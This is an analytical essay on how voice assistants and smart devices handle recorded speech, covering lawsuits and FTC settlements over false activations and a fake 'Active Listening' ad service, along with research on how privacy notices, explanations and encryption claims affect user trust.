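Users also had to find the privacy settings. *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2026) examined the privacy controls of all three assistants in September and October 2025. "Improve Siri & Dictation", the setting that governs whether Apple may review audio, was under "Analytics & Improvements" rather than in Siri's own menu. On Alexa and Siri, some privacy changes took effect late or without visible confirmation. The audit involved only three expert evaluators and four young participants,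 so its scores for each assistant mean little, but the location of a setting is easy to verify.

Human review continues because developers need examples that someone has identified as false activations in order to reduce them. In the Samsung study, people labeled de-identified interactions, and Saraswat and colleagues say the users had consented to "product improvement" under the terms of service. This arrangement is more careful than those of 2019, although Alexa users had given roughly the same consent.

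### What the courts settled

The Guardian's report led to a class action, *Lopez v. Apple*, in federal court in California. The plaintiffs alleged that Siri had recorded private conversations after false activations and that Apple had disclosed them to third parties. Apple agreed to pay $95 million, and people who had owned Siri devices in the United States between September 2014 and the end of 2024 could claim up to $20 per device, for up to five devices. Apple denied any wrongdoing in the settlement agreement, but agreed to confirm that it had deleted individual Siri recordings from before October 2019.

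Google settled a similar case, *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*, for $68 million in January 2026. It too denied wrongdoing, and said in court papers that it wanted to avoid the risk and cost of further litigation. Some plaintiffs in both cases believed the companies had used their conversations to target advertising, which both companies denied.

Both cases were based on false activations that certainly occurred and on reviews that both companies had acknowledged. But because Apple and Google settled, no court decided whether they had broken the law or a promise to their users. The payments show what the companies were willing to pay to end the cases, not whether either had spied on people.

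In 2023 the US Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, over children's use of Alexa. It alleged that Amazon had assured parents they could delete their children's voice recordings, but kept transcripts of what the children had said even after parents asked it to remove the data. According to the complaint, Amazon also kept the recordings indefinitely unless a parent intervened. Amazon paid a $25 million civil penalty but denied breaking the law. The court ordered it to delete certain data and barred it from improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete.

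If the allegations were right, Amazon broke a policy promise without any failure of hardware or cryptography, since nothing technical had ever prevented it from keeping the transcripts. Parents who pressed "delete" presumably wanted the words gone, but the complaint describes a system in which transcripts remained after the recordings were deleted.

### When the company changes the terms

A company can also disappoint users without breaking a promise, as Amazon did in 2025 when it withdrew an Echo option called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". Only owners of certain models in the United States could choose it. The speaker then transcribed their speech itself and sent Amazon only the text. The protection was modest because Amazon still received the words, but it kept voices, background noise and other people's chatter off Amazon's servers.

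Amazon ended the option on 28 March, as Ars Technica reported at the time, and moved the affected owners to a similarly named setting, "Don't Save Recordings". Under that setting, the speaker sends audio to Amazon, which promises to delete it after processing. Amazon had replaced a technical limit with a policy promise. It notified the owners by email, and there is no sign that the old limit had failed while it existed. But they had bought a speaker with a protection that Amazon later removed, and their only real alternative to accepting the change was to stop using the speaker.

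Amazon said few people had turned the option on. Those who never used it lost nothing in practice, but its removal matters to anyone judging a guarantee on a new device. Even if an engineer verifies that a feature works as described today, the company can still withdraw it later.

Google's 2026 change concerned the Chrome browser, not a voice assistant. Chrome can run a small AI model on the user's computer for tasks such as detecting scams. A blogger who writes as That Privacy Guy published two versions of the model's description in Chrome's settings. The older version said that the model ran "without sending your data to Google servers", and the newer one omitted those words. heise online's *Chrome* confirmed that the phrase had disappeared in version 148 on one of the outlet's own computers.

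The blogger offers three explanations: the old claim was false, Google was about to start sending data, or its lawyers no longer wanted to defend the wording. The blogger argues that all three are acts of bad faith, which goes further than the evidence allows. heise online considers the purpose unclear and suggests that Google might want to supplement the local model with results from its servers, or might be preparing a tool that lets websites use the model.

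The second possibility could be fairly innocent. If a website can send text to the model and receive the answer, it may pass that answer to its own server, and some websites belong to Google. The model would still run entirely on the computer, but an unqualified statement that no data reach Google would become hard to defend. Google's public statements also suggest that it did not secretly change the design. In Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, a spokesperson says the model provides scam detection "without sending your data to the cloud".

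No one has shown that a technical guarantee failed in Chrome, or that Google broke its promise while it was in effect. But Google did withdraw a written assurance, and it didn't explain why in the place where users had read it. Users who had relied on the assurance could not tell whether Google had changed the software or only the wording.

*Google just changed a major privacy setting* (Caswell, 2026) reports on a later Google change that did involve sound. A new setting called Search Services History may store images, audio and video that people use with certain AI features. Google disclosed this change through the setting itself, but Caswell suspected that many users did not know the setting existed.

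### What people do when they find out

In *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*, Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the seemingly obvious idea that people trust a company less after discovering an unexpected use of their data. One of the failures that motivated their work was Google's Nest Secure, an alarm hub with a microphone that Google had not disclosed to buyers. Google said in 2019 that it had left the microphone off the specifications by mistake and had never switched it on.

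The researchers asked owners of smart devices whether they expected the devices to handle personal data in the owners' best interests. They then showed the owners a report of which companies the devices communicated with and asked whether it confirmed their expectations. The reports covered network traffic, not audio, so the owners could see how much data each company received but not what the data contained.

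In a field study, 35 people examined real network traffic from their own homes. They had all chosen to install a monitoring tool, and another 117 people had started the study but did not finish it. In an online experiment, 132 paid participants saw a simulated report that appeared to describe their own device. Half saw a small amount of traffic to advertising companies, and half saw roughly ten times as much. The researchers revealed the deception afterwards.

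In both studies, people who felt that the report had confirmed their trust were more satisfied, in the narrow sense that they thought the device's benefits were worth the privacy risks. More satisfied people were also more inclined to keep using the device. The results differed on who wanted to block some of the traffic. In the field study, less satisfied people wanted to, while in the experiment, people who had worried about data collection before seeing the report did.

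These are mostly correlations. The researchers varied only the amount of advertising traffic, and this had surprisingly little effect. Participants who saw heavier traffic were, on average, no less satisfied and no more worried about data collection. Khatun and colleagues write in their discussion that satisfaction erodes when transparency reveals unexpected practices, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate this. Neither study measured trust the same way before and after, so neither can show that trust fell.

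The word "confirmed" is also ambiguous, because people who expected little can agree that their expectations were confirmed. In the field study, 15 of the 35 participants disagreed beforehand that their devices served their interests, yet 28 agreed afterwards that most of their expectations had been confirmed, so some participants must have been in both groups. The researchers used the same question in the experiment, but dropped it from the analysis because it fitted poorly with the other questions.

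Participants' explanations suggest that a company could do exactly what some users expect and still not have their trust. About 60% of participants in each group of the experiment said the traffic matched their expectations. Some had already known about the practices, and others were relieved to see less traffic than they had feared. But 15 people described data sharing as normal or unavoidable, including one who wrote that smart devices "are using and abusing our data".

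## How people judge where their speech and personal data go

The owner of a smart speaker can see a microphone, a light that comes on when the device responds, and sometimes a later result, such as a summary or an advert. The owner can't see what happens to the speech in between. The light looks the same whether a server deletes the speech within a second or keeps it for years. Dubois and colleagues had to examine network traffic to find out when smart speakers transmitted audio, which few owners will ever do.

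People can learn only some of what happens to their data from what companies publish. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy across the boundary*, reviewed what ten voice assistant providers disclosed about how they handle data. Five did not specify whether they encrypted it, and five left it unclear whether they anonymised it by removing details that identify a person. It can also be hard for users to confirm that their own settings have taken effect. Campbell and Shrestha (2026), in *Privacy by Voice*, note that in the audit by De Clark and colleagues, turning off Alexa's voice history took up to 36 hours to have an effect, so an owner who checked the same evening might have concluded that the setting did not work.

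People therefore have to guess the path from its two visible ends, which are what they said and what turned up afterwards.

### The belief that phones listen in order to advertise

Campbell, De Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Convenience vs. Control*, held focus groups with young Canadians about voice assistants. One participant said that when they opened Facebook Marketplace about an hour after a conversation, "suddenly all the rackets showed up". Another avoided discussing medical matters with their parents near a phone. The researchers did not check whether any phone had listened, and treat the belief that phones listen as affecting behaviour whether or not it is true.

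People have reason to suspect that their phones listen to them. Phones have microphones, advertising pays for many apps, and in 2019 people learned that strangers had been hearing clips from their voice assistants. But an ad for tennis rackets that appears after a conversation about them has other possible explanations. Free Press Journal's *Is Your Phone Listening To You* (2026) points to searches, locations and purchases, which help advertisers predict what people want. Someone who talks about rackets may well have looked up a tennis court that week.

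Coincidence also produces more matches than most people would expect. Suppose someone mentions 20 things a day that a shop might advertise, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in an advert soon afterwards for unrelated reasons:

20 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 7 matches a year

The figures are invented, but the person would probably remember those seven matches and forget the thousands of mentions that led to nothing.

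Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called phone surveillance a "persistent rumor" on The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018). His team had just tested it. In *Panoptispy*, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) examined 17,260 Android apps from Google's app store and three others, looking for any that sent sound, images or video over the network in ways users would not expect. They combined static analysis, which inspects an app's code without running it, with dynamic analysis, which runs the app and observes what it does.

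The researchers found no evidence that any app secretly switched on the microphone and sent the sound away. Fast Company's *These are the sneaky new ways that Android apps are tracking you* (2019) noted that the study had not caught Facebook's apps listening either. But TechTarget reported that several apps had recorded the screen. Some ready-made components that developers build into their apps took screenshots or video of what the user was doing and uploaded them, without telling the user or needing any permission. People who suspected their phones of spying therefore had some reason to, though the apps were recording their screens rather than their speech.

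Besides being old and limited to Android, the test could have missed an app that turned speech into text and sent only the words, because Pan and colleagues looked for media files leaving the phone. Such an app would also be much harder to notice. An hour of speech compressed at 16 kilobits per second takes up about 7 megabytes, while a transcript at 150 words a minute takes up about 54 kilobytes, less than a hundredth as much. Transcribing speech all day would have been demanding for a phone in 2018, but Siri Recap now has the phone transcribe conversations routinely, so the old result is weaker evidence of what a phone could do in 2026. It remains good evidence of what thousands of real apps were doing, and the later experiment on smart speakers found no deliberate eavesdropping either.

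### The company that claimed to be listening

In 2023 the American marketing company Cox Media Group (CMG) began to advertise roughly the practice that the Northeastern researchers had failed to find. It sold small businesses a service called Active Listening, which supposedly used conversations near smart devices to identify people who were about to buy something. CMG's supplier, MindSift, provided much of the sales language. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*, MindSift's presentations included the line "Yes, your devices are listening to you", and it encouraged CMG to ask customers, "Where do you want us to listen?" MindSift also wrote replies for CMG to send to sceptical customers, including one that put voice at 40% to 50% of the behavioural data used.

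The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in May 2026 that the service used no voice data at all. Businesses instead received lists of email addresses, which the sellers had bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup. The lists were not local, so a business that wanted customers within ten miles of Orlando would have received names from all over the country. CMG and two smaller firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000, most of it from CMG, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August.

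The money compensates CMG's customers, the small businesses that paid for surveillance and did not receive it. Because the companies settled, the FTC did not have to prove its allegations at trial, and it made no finding about the rest of the advertising industry. The case did remove the most explicit public claim that such listening goes on. The FTC also warned that the service would have broken the law if it had worked, because CMG and its partners treated people's acceptance of an app's compulsory terms as consent to use their voices.

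For about two and a half years, anyone who believed that phones listen for advertisers could point to an advertising company that said so. Apple, Google and Amazon could truthfully deny the practice and still face customers who had seen the sales pitch. If the companies' denials are accurate, people doubted a limit on listening that in fact held. That doubt is hard to remove because ordinary owners have no test that would show a phone never listens.

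### How much riskier the internet seems than the home

Advertisers are one place people suspect their data go. Zhang and colleagues asked more generally how much the destination matters to people. They began with six focus groups, totalling 21 voice assistant owners in China. Participants most often talked about how far their data travelled, how sensitive the data were and who received them.

The researchers then surveyed 412 adults in China, most aged 26 to 35 and most with a bachelor's degree. Each participant rated 35 to 40 of 72 combinations of a task and a piece of data, such as a person's location when calling a taxi. For each combination, they rated the privacy risk from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest) for several places the data might go. The researchers interviewed 40 of the participants afterwards.

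| Where the data go | Mean perceived risk (1–7) | Difference from staying on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the device | 4.59 | – |
| Other devices in the home | 4.55 | −0.04 |
| Over the internet | 4.89 | +0.30 |
| The assistant's provider | 4.66 | +0.07 |
| Third-party companies | 4.85 | +0.26 |

Participants saw clear jumps in risk when data left the home and when it passed from the provider to another company. Zhang and colleagues call both points critical boundaries. One interviewee compared sharing with third parties to "hiring a bodyguard who then invites strangers into your house". Another said their guard went up as soon as data left the home.

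On a scale with a range of six points, the difference between the home and the internet is 0.34 points, and the difference between the provider and third parties is 0.19. Both differences are small but statistically significant, meaning that chance alone is unlikely to explain them. Participants largely agreed on the order of the conditions within most categories of data, but across all the data combined, their agreement was weak by the paper's own standard.

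The survey's length may have contributed to the small gaps. Someone who rates dozens of similar items may start giving similar answers, although participants took five 90-second breaks to reduce fatigue. But showing people the home and the internet side by side could have prompted them to exaggerate the contrast.

The top row of the table may matter more to a company than the gaps below it. People rated the risk of data that never left the device at 4.59, above the midpoint of the scale. If the ratings can be taken at face value, most of the perceived risk exists before any data leave the device, and moving the analysis from a server to the device would remove only a little of it. The survey does not show what participants had in mind. They may have been thinking of thieves, relatives or hackers, or they may not have believed that the data would stay on the device.

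Purpose also affected perceived risk, much as the theory of contextual integrity would predict. Sending location data out of the home to call a taxi raised it by 0.28 points, and one participant described this as an agreed exchange for the service. Sending account details out of the home to view a map raised it by 0.56 points. A taxi driver obviously needs the passenger's location, but it is not obvious why viewing a map would require account details.

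### What encryption and anonymisation change

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to rate some of the same data flows with a safeguard in place. The researchers compared each protected flow with the unprotected one, and with data that stayed in the home or on the device, across five categories: multimedia, health, contact, consumption and search.

| Safeguard | Categories in which it lowered perceived risk | Categories in which risk was still higher than for local data |
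|---|---|---|
| Encryption over the internet | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Anonymisation, data held by the provider | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Anonymisation, data shared with third parties | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

In every category, encryption lowered the perceived risk of sending data over the internet to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of keeping the data at home. The two levels may still differ, but the same participants rated unencrypted transmission as clearly riskier, so a large remaining difference would probably have shown up. This result nevertheless appears in the paper under a heading about the failure of technical measures. That heading fits the results for third-party sharing, but the encryption result suggests that safeguards can sometimes reassure people.

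The result is narrower than a company might like, because the survey presented encryption as a fact. It therefore shows how people feel once they accept that a safeguard exists, whereas a real company first has to persuade them that it does. Encryption also lowered the rating only to the level of data at home, which was still above the middle of the scale. In the interviews, participants pointed out that encryption protects data on the way to a company but not from the company once it has decrypted them, which is true of an ordinary cloud service. Private Cloud Compute is meant to close this gap, but the survey didn't cover anything like it.

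Anonymisation helped less when the data went to third parties. It still lowered the perceived risk in most categories, but not to the level of data kept on the device. The reduction varied widely by category. It was 0.22 points for the history involved in sending emails and 0.01 points for preferences in sound games.

Participants had two kinds of doubt, and companies would have to answer them differently. Some doubted the recipients' motives, which trust research calls a doubt about benevolence. One said that third parties' goals "aren't necessarily aligned with user interests". Others doubted that certain data could be anonymised at all. One could not see how anyone would anonymise the layout or the sounds of a home, and said it felt "like putting tape over a crack". Better evidence of a company's good character would not answer this second objection, which has some force because Belgian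 journalists had traced people from Google Assistant clips that carried no account names.

The study measured opinions about voice assistants in one country, among people who were probably more educated and more comfortable with technology than average. It did not observe their behavior, and a person who rates third-party sharing at 5 may still install the app.

### Constant listening and unclear retention

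The focus groups run by Campbell and colleagues were much smaller, with 26 people aged 16 to 24 in five sessions. They cannot show how common any view is, but they let people explain in their own words what they thought was happening.

Some of the unease came from correct information. One participant described assistants as "always listening in order to be voice activated", which is true of any device with a wake word. None of the comments the researchers quote mentions that the device is supposed to discard the sound unless it detects the wake word. To someone who doesn't know this, an always-on microphone sounds like constant recording.

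Storage was the other main worry. One participant wanted to know what happened to "the recording of your voice and whether that's saved somewhere". A young owner can't learn the answer just once, because companies' practices differ and have changed. Several participants said they could not find the relevant controls, and one rated their confidence in using them at zero.

Visible controls did not always reassure participants. One who had an Alexa device knew about its mute button but was not certain it worked. Others unplugged their speakers, and one said they had disconnected the microphone inside their phone and used Bluetooth for calls. These measures are inconvenient, but they are easier to verify than a setting in a menu, because people can see that an unplugged speaker has no power.

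Opinions in the groups differed. One participant did not care how companies used their data, and another felt that devices would keep listening whatever anyone did. Both might leave every privacy setting unchanged, so a company could not tell from usage figures alone whether customers did not care or had given up.

Campbell and Shrestha followed the focus groups with a survey of 469 Canadians in the same age range who had recently used a voice assistant. On a scale from 1 to 5, perceived privacy risk averaged 3.61, confidence in managing privacy 2.97, and "algorithmic transparency and trust" 2.52, the lowest of the five things they measured. That last score covers more than trust, since only one of its four questions is directly about whether people trust manufacturers with voice data. The others are about whether respondents understand what the assistant collects, whether apps explain their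 processing openly, and whether their recommendations are fair. Someone could trust Apple a good deal and still score low because they didn't know what Siri stores.

The researchers then estimated how these attitudes relate to protective actions such as deleting voice history or refusing a feature. Confidence had a standardised coefficient of 0.373, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in confidence went with a rise of 0.373 standard deviations in protective behaviour, other things being equal. For perceived risk it was 0.343, so the finding that confidence is the strongest predictor rests on a narrow lead. Transparency and trust had almost no direct link, at 0.010. They were associated with more confidence, though, and through it with more protection:

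0.434 (trust to confidence) × 0.373 (confidence to protection) ≈ 0.162

Trusting users in this survey were not less careful, probably because people who understand what an assistant does also know where its controls are. The survey took place at a single time, so using the controls successfully could also have made people more confident and trusting.

Campbell, Sheikho Al Jasem and Shrestha (2026) used the same responses in *Negotiating Privacy with Smart Voice Assistants*. They put perceived risk and perceived benefit on a common scale and subtracted benefit from risk. A positive score means that a person weighs risk more heavily against benefit than the average respondent does. People who used an assistant daily scored −0.95 on average, and people who rarely used one scored +0.88. Regular use may make people comfortable, or people who were uncomfortable from the start may have stopped using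 their assistants. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but in either case a company that consults only its regular users will underestimate how worried people are.

The paper also reports that daily users have a weaker sense of control relative to benefits. This finding needs careful interpretation because the index subtracts perceived benefit from a combined score for confidence and trust. A daily user who finds the assistant more useful will get a lower score even if they feel as much in control as everyone else.

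### When people accept that the data are private

Assistants can draw on more than audio. Ahmed (2026) explains in *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* that Siri in iOS 27, Apple's 2026 phone software, can use messages, emails and other personal information to answer questions. Ahmed thinks this may be less invasive than it first sounds. To run errands across several apps, the assistant needs deep access to data that Apple spent years walling off, a tension Sullivan (2026) describes in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*.

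Some people accept the privacy claims and still dislike the feature. In *Siri AI may be privacy-first*, Pritchard (2026) writes, "Useful? Maybe. Private? Sure. But it still doesn't sit right with me." This opinion column is evidence of only one person's reaction, but doubts about the privacy of Apple's servers don't explain that reaction.

A likely reason is that limits on who receives data do not limit what software can infer from it. A phone might hold a weekly clinic appointment, a message turning down a glass of wine and a receipt for vitamins. The owner knows about each of these, and none is especially revealing. An assistant that combined them might infer a pregnancy and suggest baby names. Every protection could have worked, and no outsider would have learned anything, but the owner would find that software had inferred something they had told nobody. If a colleague saw the suggestion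 on the screen, the harm would go beyond the owner's discomfort, because the colleague could learn of the pregnancy too.

Personal data can also leave its original setting when the assistant makes no mistake and the data isn't secret. For example, an assistant might answer a question about dinner plans by bringing up a message a friend sent three years ago, which the phone's owner may have forgotten. The message has stayed on the phone, but it is now being used outside the conversation the friend wrote it for.

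Participants in the Chinese study also counted such conclusions as private information. One realised that data from a smart light could reveal when they slept, and began to see their energy use as something to protect. In the survey, the average risk rating for data about the home environment, which an assistant might pick up during a voice game, was 5.00 when the data went over the internet and 4.99 when they went to third parties. These ratings are only slightly above the averages for all data, 4.89 and 4.85, and well below the 5.28 for payment details in online shopping, so respondents apparently considered inferences sensitive, but not uniquely so.

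Zhang and colleagues also found that participants worried significantly less about this kind of data when it stayed within the home. Keeping an inference local therefore seems to help, which is a point in favour of Apple's approach and a reason not to generalise from Pritchard. But the survey questions were about risk, which may not describe how people react to an assistant that knows too much. A person can think harm is unlikely and still not want the phone to bring up an old message from a friend.

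## How explanations, privacy notices and wording change trust

People who can't see what happens to their speech depend largely on what the company tells them, so companies can respond to their unease by explaining more. Experiments on voice assistants, websites and wearable devices suggest that this can raise or lower trust, depending on what the explanation contains and what people would otherwise have seen.

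### Explaining a fictional assistant

Seymour and Such (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss?*, analysed 1,290 survey responses from voice assistant owners in Britain. Each participant read a short description of a fictional assistant that worked entirely offline, used its maker's online services, or connected to services from other companies, such as a coffee seller. Every description explained how the assistant carried out a command. The researchers added or left out three kinds of detail, which they called trust, privacy and security, giving eight explanations for each level of connectivity and 24 versions in all.

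These labels can mislead, since the "trust" details were mostly about malfunctions. The assistant might mistake ordinary talk for its wake word and record it, stop working without an internet connection, or open the wrong service. The "privacy" details were fairly frank. In the version with other companies' services, the provider stored recordings on its servers and used them to improve speech recognition, and each company had its own rules about what it collected and how long it kept it. The "security" details covered risks such as a child trying to buy things or a fraudulent service imitating a real one.

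Participants then rated eight statements about trust, privacy and security on a seven-point scale. The table shows how some of their concerns differed between versions. A plus sign means more concern, and a dash means Seymour and Such reported no significant difference.

| Versions compared | The assistant will fail | A privacy breach is likely | Burglary or fraud is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's online services, against offline | +0.50 | +0.53 | +0.56 |
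| Other companies' services, against offline | +0.51 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Privacy and "trust" details, against privacy details alone | +0.84 | – | – |
| "Trust" details, against privacy details | +0.81 | +0.66 | – |
| Security details, against privacy details | +0.66 | +0.61 | – |
| "Trust" and security details, against neither | +0.53 | – | – |

The third row has the clearest result for the "trust" details. Two groups read the same kind of privacy information, and the group that also read about malfunctions was 0.84 points less confident that the assistant would work as expected. An accurate warning ought to lower confidence if people had overrated the assistant, so the drop may be an improvement. The result therefore does not show that disclosure in general backfires.

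In Seymour and Such's experiment, people who read only the privacy details worried less about privacy than people who read about malfunctions or security threats. Seymour and Such report no significant difference between the privacy details and a plain description of how the assistant worked. Adding privacy details to the "trust" details made no significant difference either. These results are narrower than their conclusion that privacy explanations relieved privacy concerns. However, only about 160 people read each type of explanation, so the experiment might have missed a modest benefit.

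A frank account of stored recordings didn't measurably alarm people, although Seymour and Such had expected it to make them less comfortable. They suggest that participants may have feared something worse, or been reassured that somebody had thought about privacy at all.

Neither the explanation nor the level of connectivity significantly affected responses to the statement meant to measure belief in a company's benevolence, or good intentions. The integrity statement was about whether the manufacturer would use data only with explicit consent. Responses to it differed only between the offline assistant and the one that used other companies' services, by 0.33 points.

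This is partly due to the study's design. The descriptions named no manufacturer, and Seymour and Such acknowledge that they did not try to change beliefs about benevolence or integrity. Participants seem to have relied instead on their opinion of the company that makes their own assistant.

The benevolence statement was also an odd measure. It was about whether people would avoid using an assistant because companies collect data about their domestic habits, which depends on much more than whether a company means well. People who scored high on the other concerns tended to score low on this one, so they may have read it differently, or the scoring may have been reversed. Reversed scoring would not have hidden a difference between the groups, but the experiment is still only weak evidence that explanations cannot affect perceived benevolence.

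### Why a privacy notice can put customers off

A privacy notice is more formal than an explanation because it can legally bind the company. In *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, Brough, Norton and colleagues (2022) found that most managers they surveyed expected a notice to make customers feel more secure. The researchers then tested this on real and imagined purchases, and mostly found that notices made customers feel less secure.

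Their field study took place at Borrowell, a Canadian financial technology company whose nine-step enrolment process asks for income, date of birth and access to a credit report. In Today in Digital's *The Uncomfortable Truth About Privacy Consent Banners*, Brough explains that some visitors, chosen at random, saw only a link to the privacy policy at the start of the process, while others first saw a description of the company's commitment to protecting personal information. Over seven days, visitors who saw the description were significantly less likely to enrol.

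Brough estimated that displaying the description could cost Borrowell hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The estimate extrapolates from a single week and depends on how many people visit the site and how much each customer is worth, so it gives little idea of how many people the description put off. Both groups could also open the full policy, so the study measured the effect of showing people the protections, not the effect of having a policy.

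The online experiments showed a similar pattern. Formal notices reduced trust and interest in buying even when they emphasised protection or omitted practices that might worry people, so customers were not just reacting to bad news in the notice. Brough and colleagues compare the effect to bulletproof glass, which protects people but also makes them think about being shot. The field study and online experiments involved nearly 20,000 people, which makes the direction of the results more convincing, but with that many participants even a small difference can be statistically significant.

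*Psychology of Privacy*, a set of teaching notes on the research, adds a possible mechanism. People often treat privacy as a social contract with unwritten norms, and a formal notice makes the relationship feel more like a legal one. The notes cite an earlier experiment with a game that depended on trust, played over several rounds. Players who began with a formal contract later trusted each other less than players who had never had one. This fits Mayer and his co-authors' argument that strong controls can let people cooperate without building trust.

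In Ohio State's *Online privacy notices*, Norton distinguishes notices that stress a company's competence from those that stress its good intentions. He thinks people become protective when a company mentions their personal data, and that it helps to show them that the company wants the same thing they do. To test this, the researchers added phrases that express care, such as "We care about protecting your privacy", which reduced or eliminated the harm from the notice. Beck and Sanwal, in *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, a summary and interview about the research, report that in one experiment people were more interested in buying when they saw a 22-word notice that included a six-word caring phrase than when they saw no notice.

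A caring phrase can be hard to tell from a formal assurance. Another of Brough's examples, "We're committed to the protection of your information", sounds much like his description of the text that reduced enrolment at Borrowell. A company could not safely assume that every friendly sentence about commitment would help.

The drop in trust also disappeared when customers already had a reason to be distrustful. Many people suspect microphones before they read anything about them, so a notice on an always-listening watch might do less harm than the same notice on a shopping site, although Brough and colleagues did not test this. Beck and Sanwal go further and call notices "helpful" for distrustful customers, but Brough and colleagues claim in their abstract only that the harm did not occur.

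Companies can't always avoid the problem by saying nothing about privacy. In their last experiment, the researchers used the privacy labels that Apple requires in its App Store. People were less interested in an app when it showed either a completed label or a conspicuous statement that the developer had supplied no details. As more companies publish labels, people are more likely to notice when a company doesn't, which makes saying nothing less effective.

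### What similar experiments found

In *Culture, Privacy, and Trust in E-commerce*, published before Brough and colleagues' paper, Broeder (2020) showed 237 people from the Netherlands and Romania a wardrobe for sale in a fictional web shop, with or without a privacy notice. The notice had no direct effect on whether they intended to buy, though Broeder found an indirect effect through trust. Brough and colleagues, by contrast, reported a clear fall in purchase interest. But Broeder's study was far smaller and had a different product, notice and participants, so it can't count as a failed replication.

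The content of a notice also matters if people see it. *Bolder is Better* (2021) tested notices of fewer than 60 words. People remembered a notice better when it filled its own screen than when it was behind a link or mixed with information about the app's features. People who noticed intrusive uses of data trusted the company less and were less inclined to use the product. The paper contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Metzger, in which privacy assurances had no significant effect on students' trust in an online shop, even when the shop's policy was weak. One possible reason is that many students paid little attention to the policy.

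Two studies found that fuller or clearer notices increased trust. In *How Communicating about the Privacy Notice Impacts Trust*, Testi and Gistri showed three groups, totalling 180 Italians, different privacy notices for a hypothetical AI health app. On a five-point scale, average trust in the brand was 2.60 when the notice covered only what data the app collected, 2.96 when it also explained how the company processed the data, and 3.29 when it also explained who received the data. In *Transparency by design*, Magrizos, Campora and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 286 people on wearable devices, which are closer to a listening watch than a health app is. Privacy policies with explanatory graphics increased trust in the company and made its advertising seem less intrusive, partly because people felt the company had a justification for collecting the data.

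These results address a different question from Brough's, although they appear to show the opposite. Everyone in Testi and Gistri's experiment saw a notice, so everyone had a reason to think about privacy. A person who learns that an app collects health data, but not who receives them, may worry more than someone who gets the full account or someone who never thought about the matter. Raising the subject may reduce trust, and a partial explanation may reduce it further. Neither experiment could test this, because neither compared a partial notice, a full notice and no notice together.

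If this explanation is right, a company selling a listening watch risks less than Borrowell did by explaining its privacy practices in detail, because the watch already makes people think about privacy.

### A made-up technology that reassured people

People can feel reassured for reasons unrelated to how well a company protects them. Agahari, Dirksen and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Importance of Being Earnest* using a nonexistent technology.

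The researchers, some of them at Delft University of Technology, asked 1,457 people in Britain to imagine selling data about their driving through an online marketplace. Buyers would see only the results of analyses, never individual records. In the description given to one group, the marketplace could read all the data and ran the analyses itself. A second group read that the marketplace used multi-party computation, a real set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result together without revealing their own data to each other. According to that description, the data would be encrypted and stored only in the participant's car. The third group read a description with much the same wording, but about "Data Computation Protection", which the researchers had invented.

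| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Marketplace can read the data | Real technology | Invented technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over one's data | 2.99 | 3.51 | 3.55 |
| Trust in the data buyers | 2.96 | 3.16 | 3.12 |
| Trust in the marketplace operator | 3.37 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Willingness to share data | 2.83 | 3.08 | 3.02 |

Both the real and the invented technology increased people's sense of control, their trust in the buyers and their willingness to share. Their effects did not differ significantly, and the largest reported difference was 0.06 points.

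Someone whose data really do stay encrypted in their car has good reason to feel more in control, whatever the technology is called, so participants were not necessarily being gullible. But they had no way to check whether the promise was true, and most customers don't either. Agahari and colleagues call the result a "false sense of privacy". The same caution applies to the Chinese survey in which encryption lowered perceived risk.

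The experiment had no group that read the same promises without a technology's name, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the promises and how much from the impression that advanced technology was at work. It was also hypothetical, so nobody handed over any driving data.

Trust in the marketplace operator rose by only 0.09 points with either technology, which could easily be chance (p = 0.11). People became more willing to share their data without clearly trusting the operator more, even though they had only its word that the technology worked. Technical claims may therefore help sell a product without much changing people's opinion of its maker.

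An honest company might therefore spend years building a protection and gain no more from announcing it than a dishonest competitor gains from falsely claiming to have one. Economists who study signalling would say that a claim is informative only if it is harder for a dishonest company to make. The phrases that helped in the research by Brough and colleagues don't meet this condition, since any company can write that it cares. Brough points out that they give customers no legal protection. His team found few such phrases in a random sample of notices from NASDAQ-listed companies, but they will probably become more common because they work.

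Agahari and colleagues recommend that companies describe what a protection achieves instead of naming the technology behind it. For example, a promise that only the sender and the recipient can read a message is easier to understand than a reference to "asymmetric end-to-end encryption", and an auditor can test it. The researchers want independent bodies to check such claims and certify those that are true. Apple has gone some way towards this by letting outsiders inspect the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers. A company making false claims would risk exposure if it did the same. But people can take the inspections into account only if they know about them and believe they are meaningful.

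### What viewers learned from privacy advertisements

Shen, Alashwali and Cranor interviewed 24 people in the United States in 2023 for *What Do Privacy Advertisements Communicate to Consumers?*. The interviews covered privacy campaigns by Apple, Samsung, WhatsApp, DuckDuckGo and Twitter. Four of the campaigns were videos, and Twitter's was a game. Six participants each watched two videos, so the researchers collected 30 responses.

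Participants described their impression of the company before and after the campaign. It improved in 13 responses, stayed the same in 12 and worsened in 5. In seven of the 13 cases, participants attributed the improvement to knowing more about the company's privacy features. None of the five worsened impressions concerned Apple or Samsung, which most viewers of their campaigns already liked.

These numbers cannot show how well such campaigns work on the public. The sample was small, ten participants were acquaintances of the first author or people they had referred, and no comparison group watched an unrelated advertisement. Some people may have spoken more kindly of a company just because an interviewer had shown them its video. The reasons people gave are more useful than the numbers.

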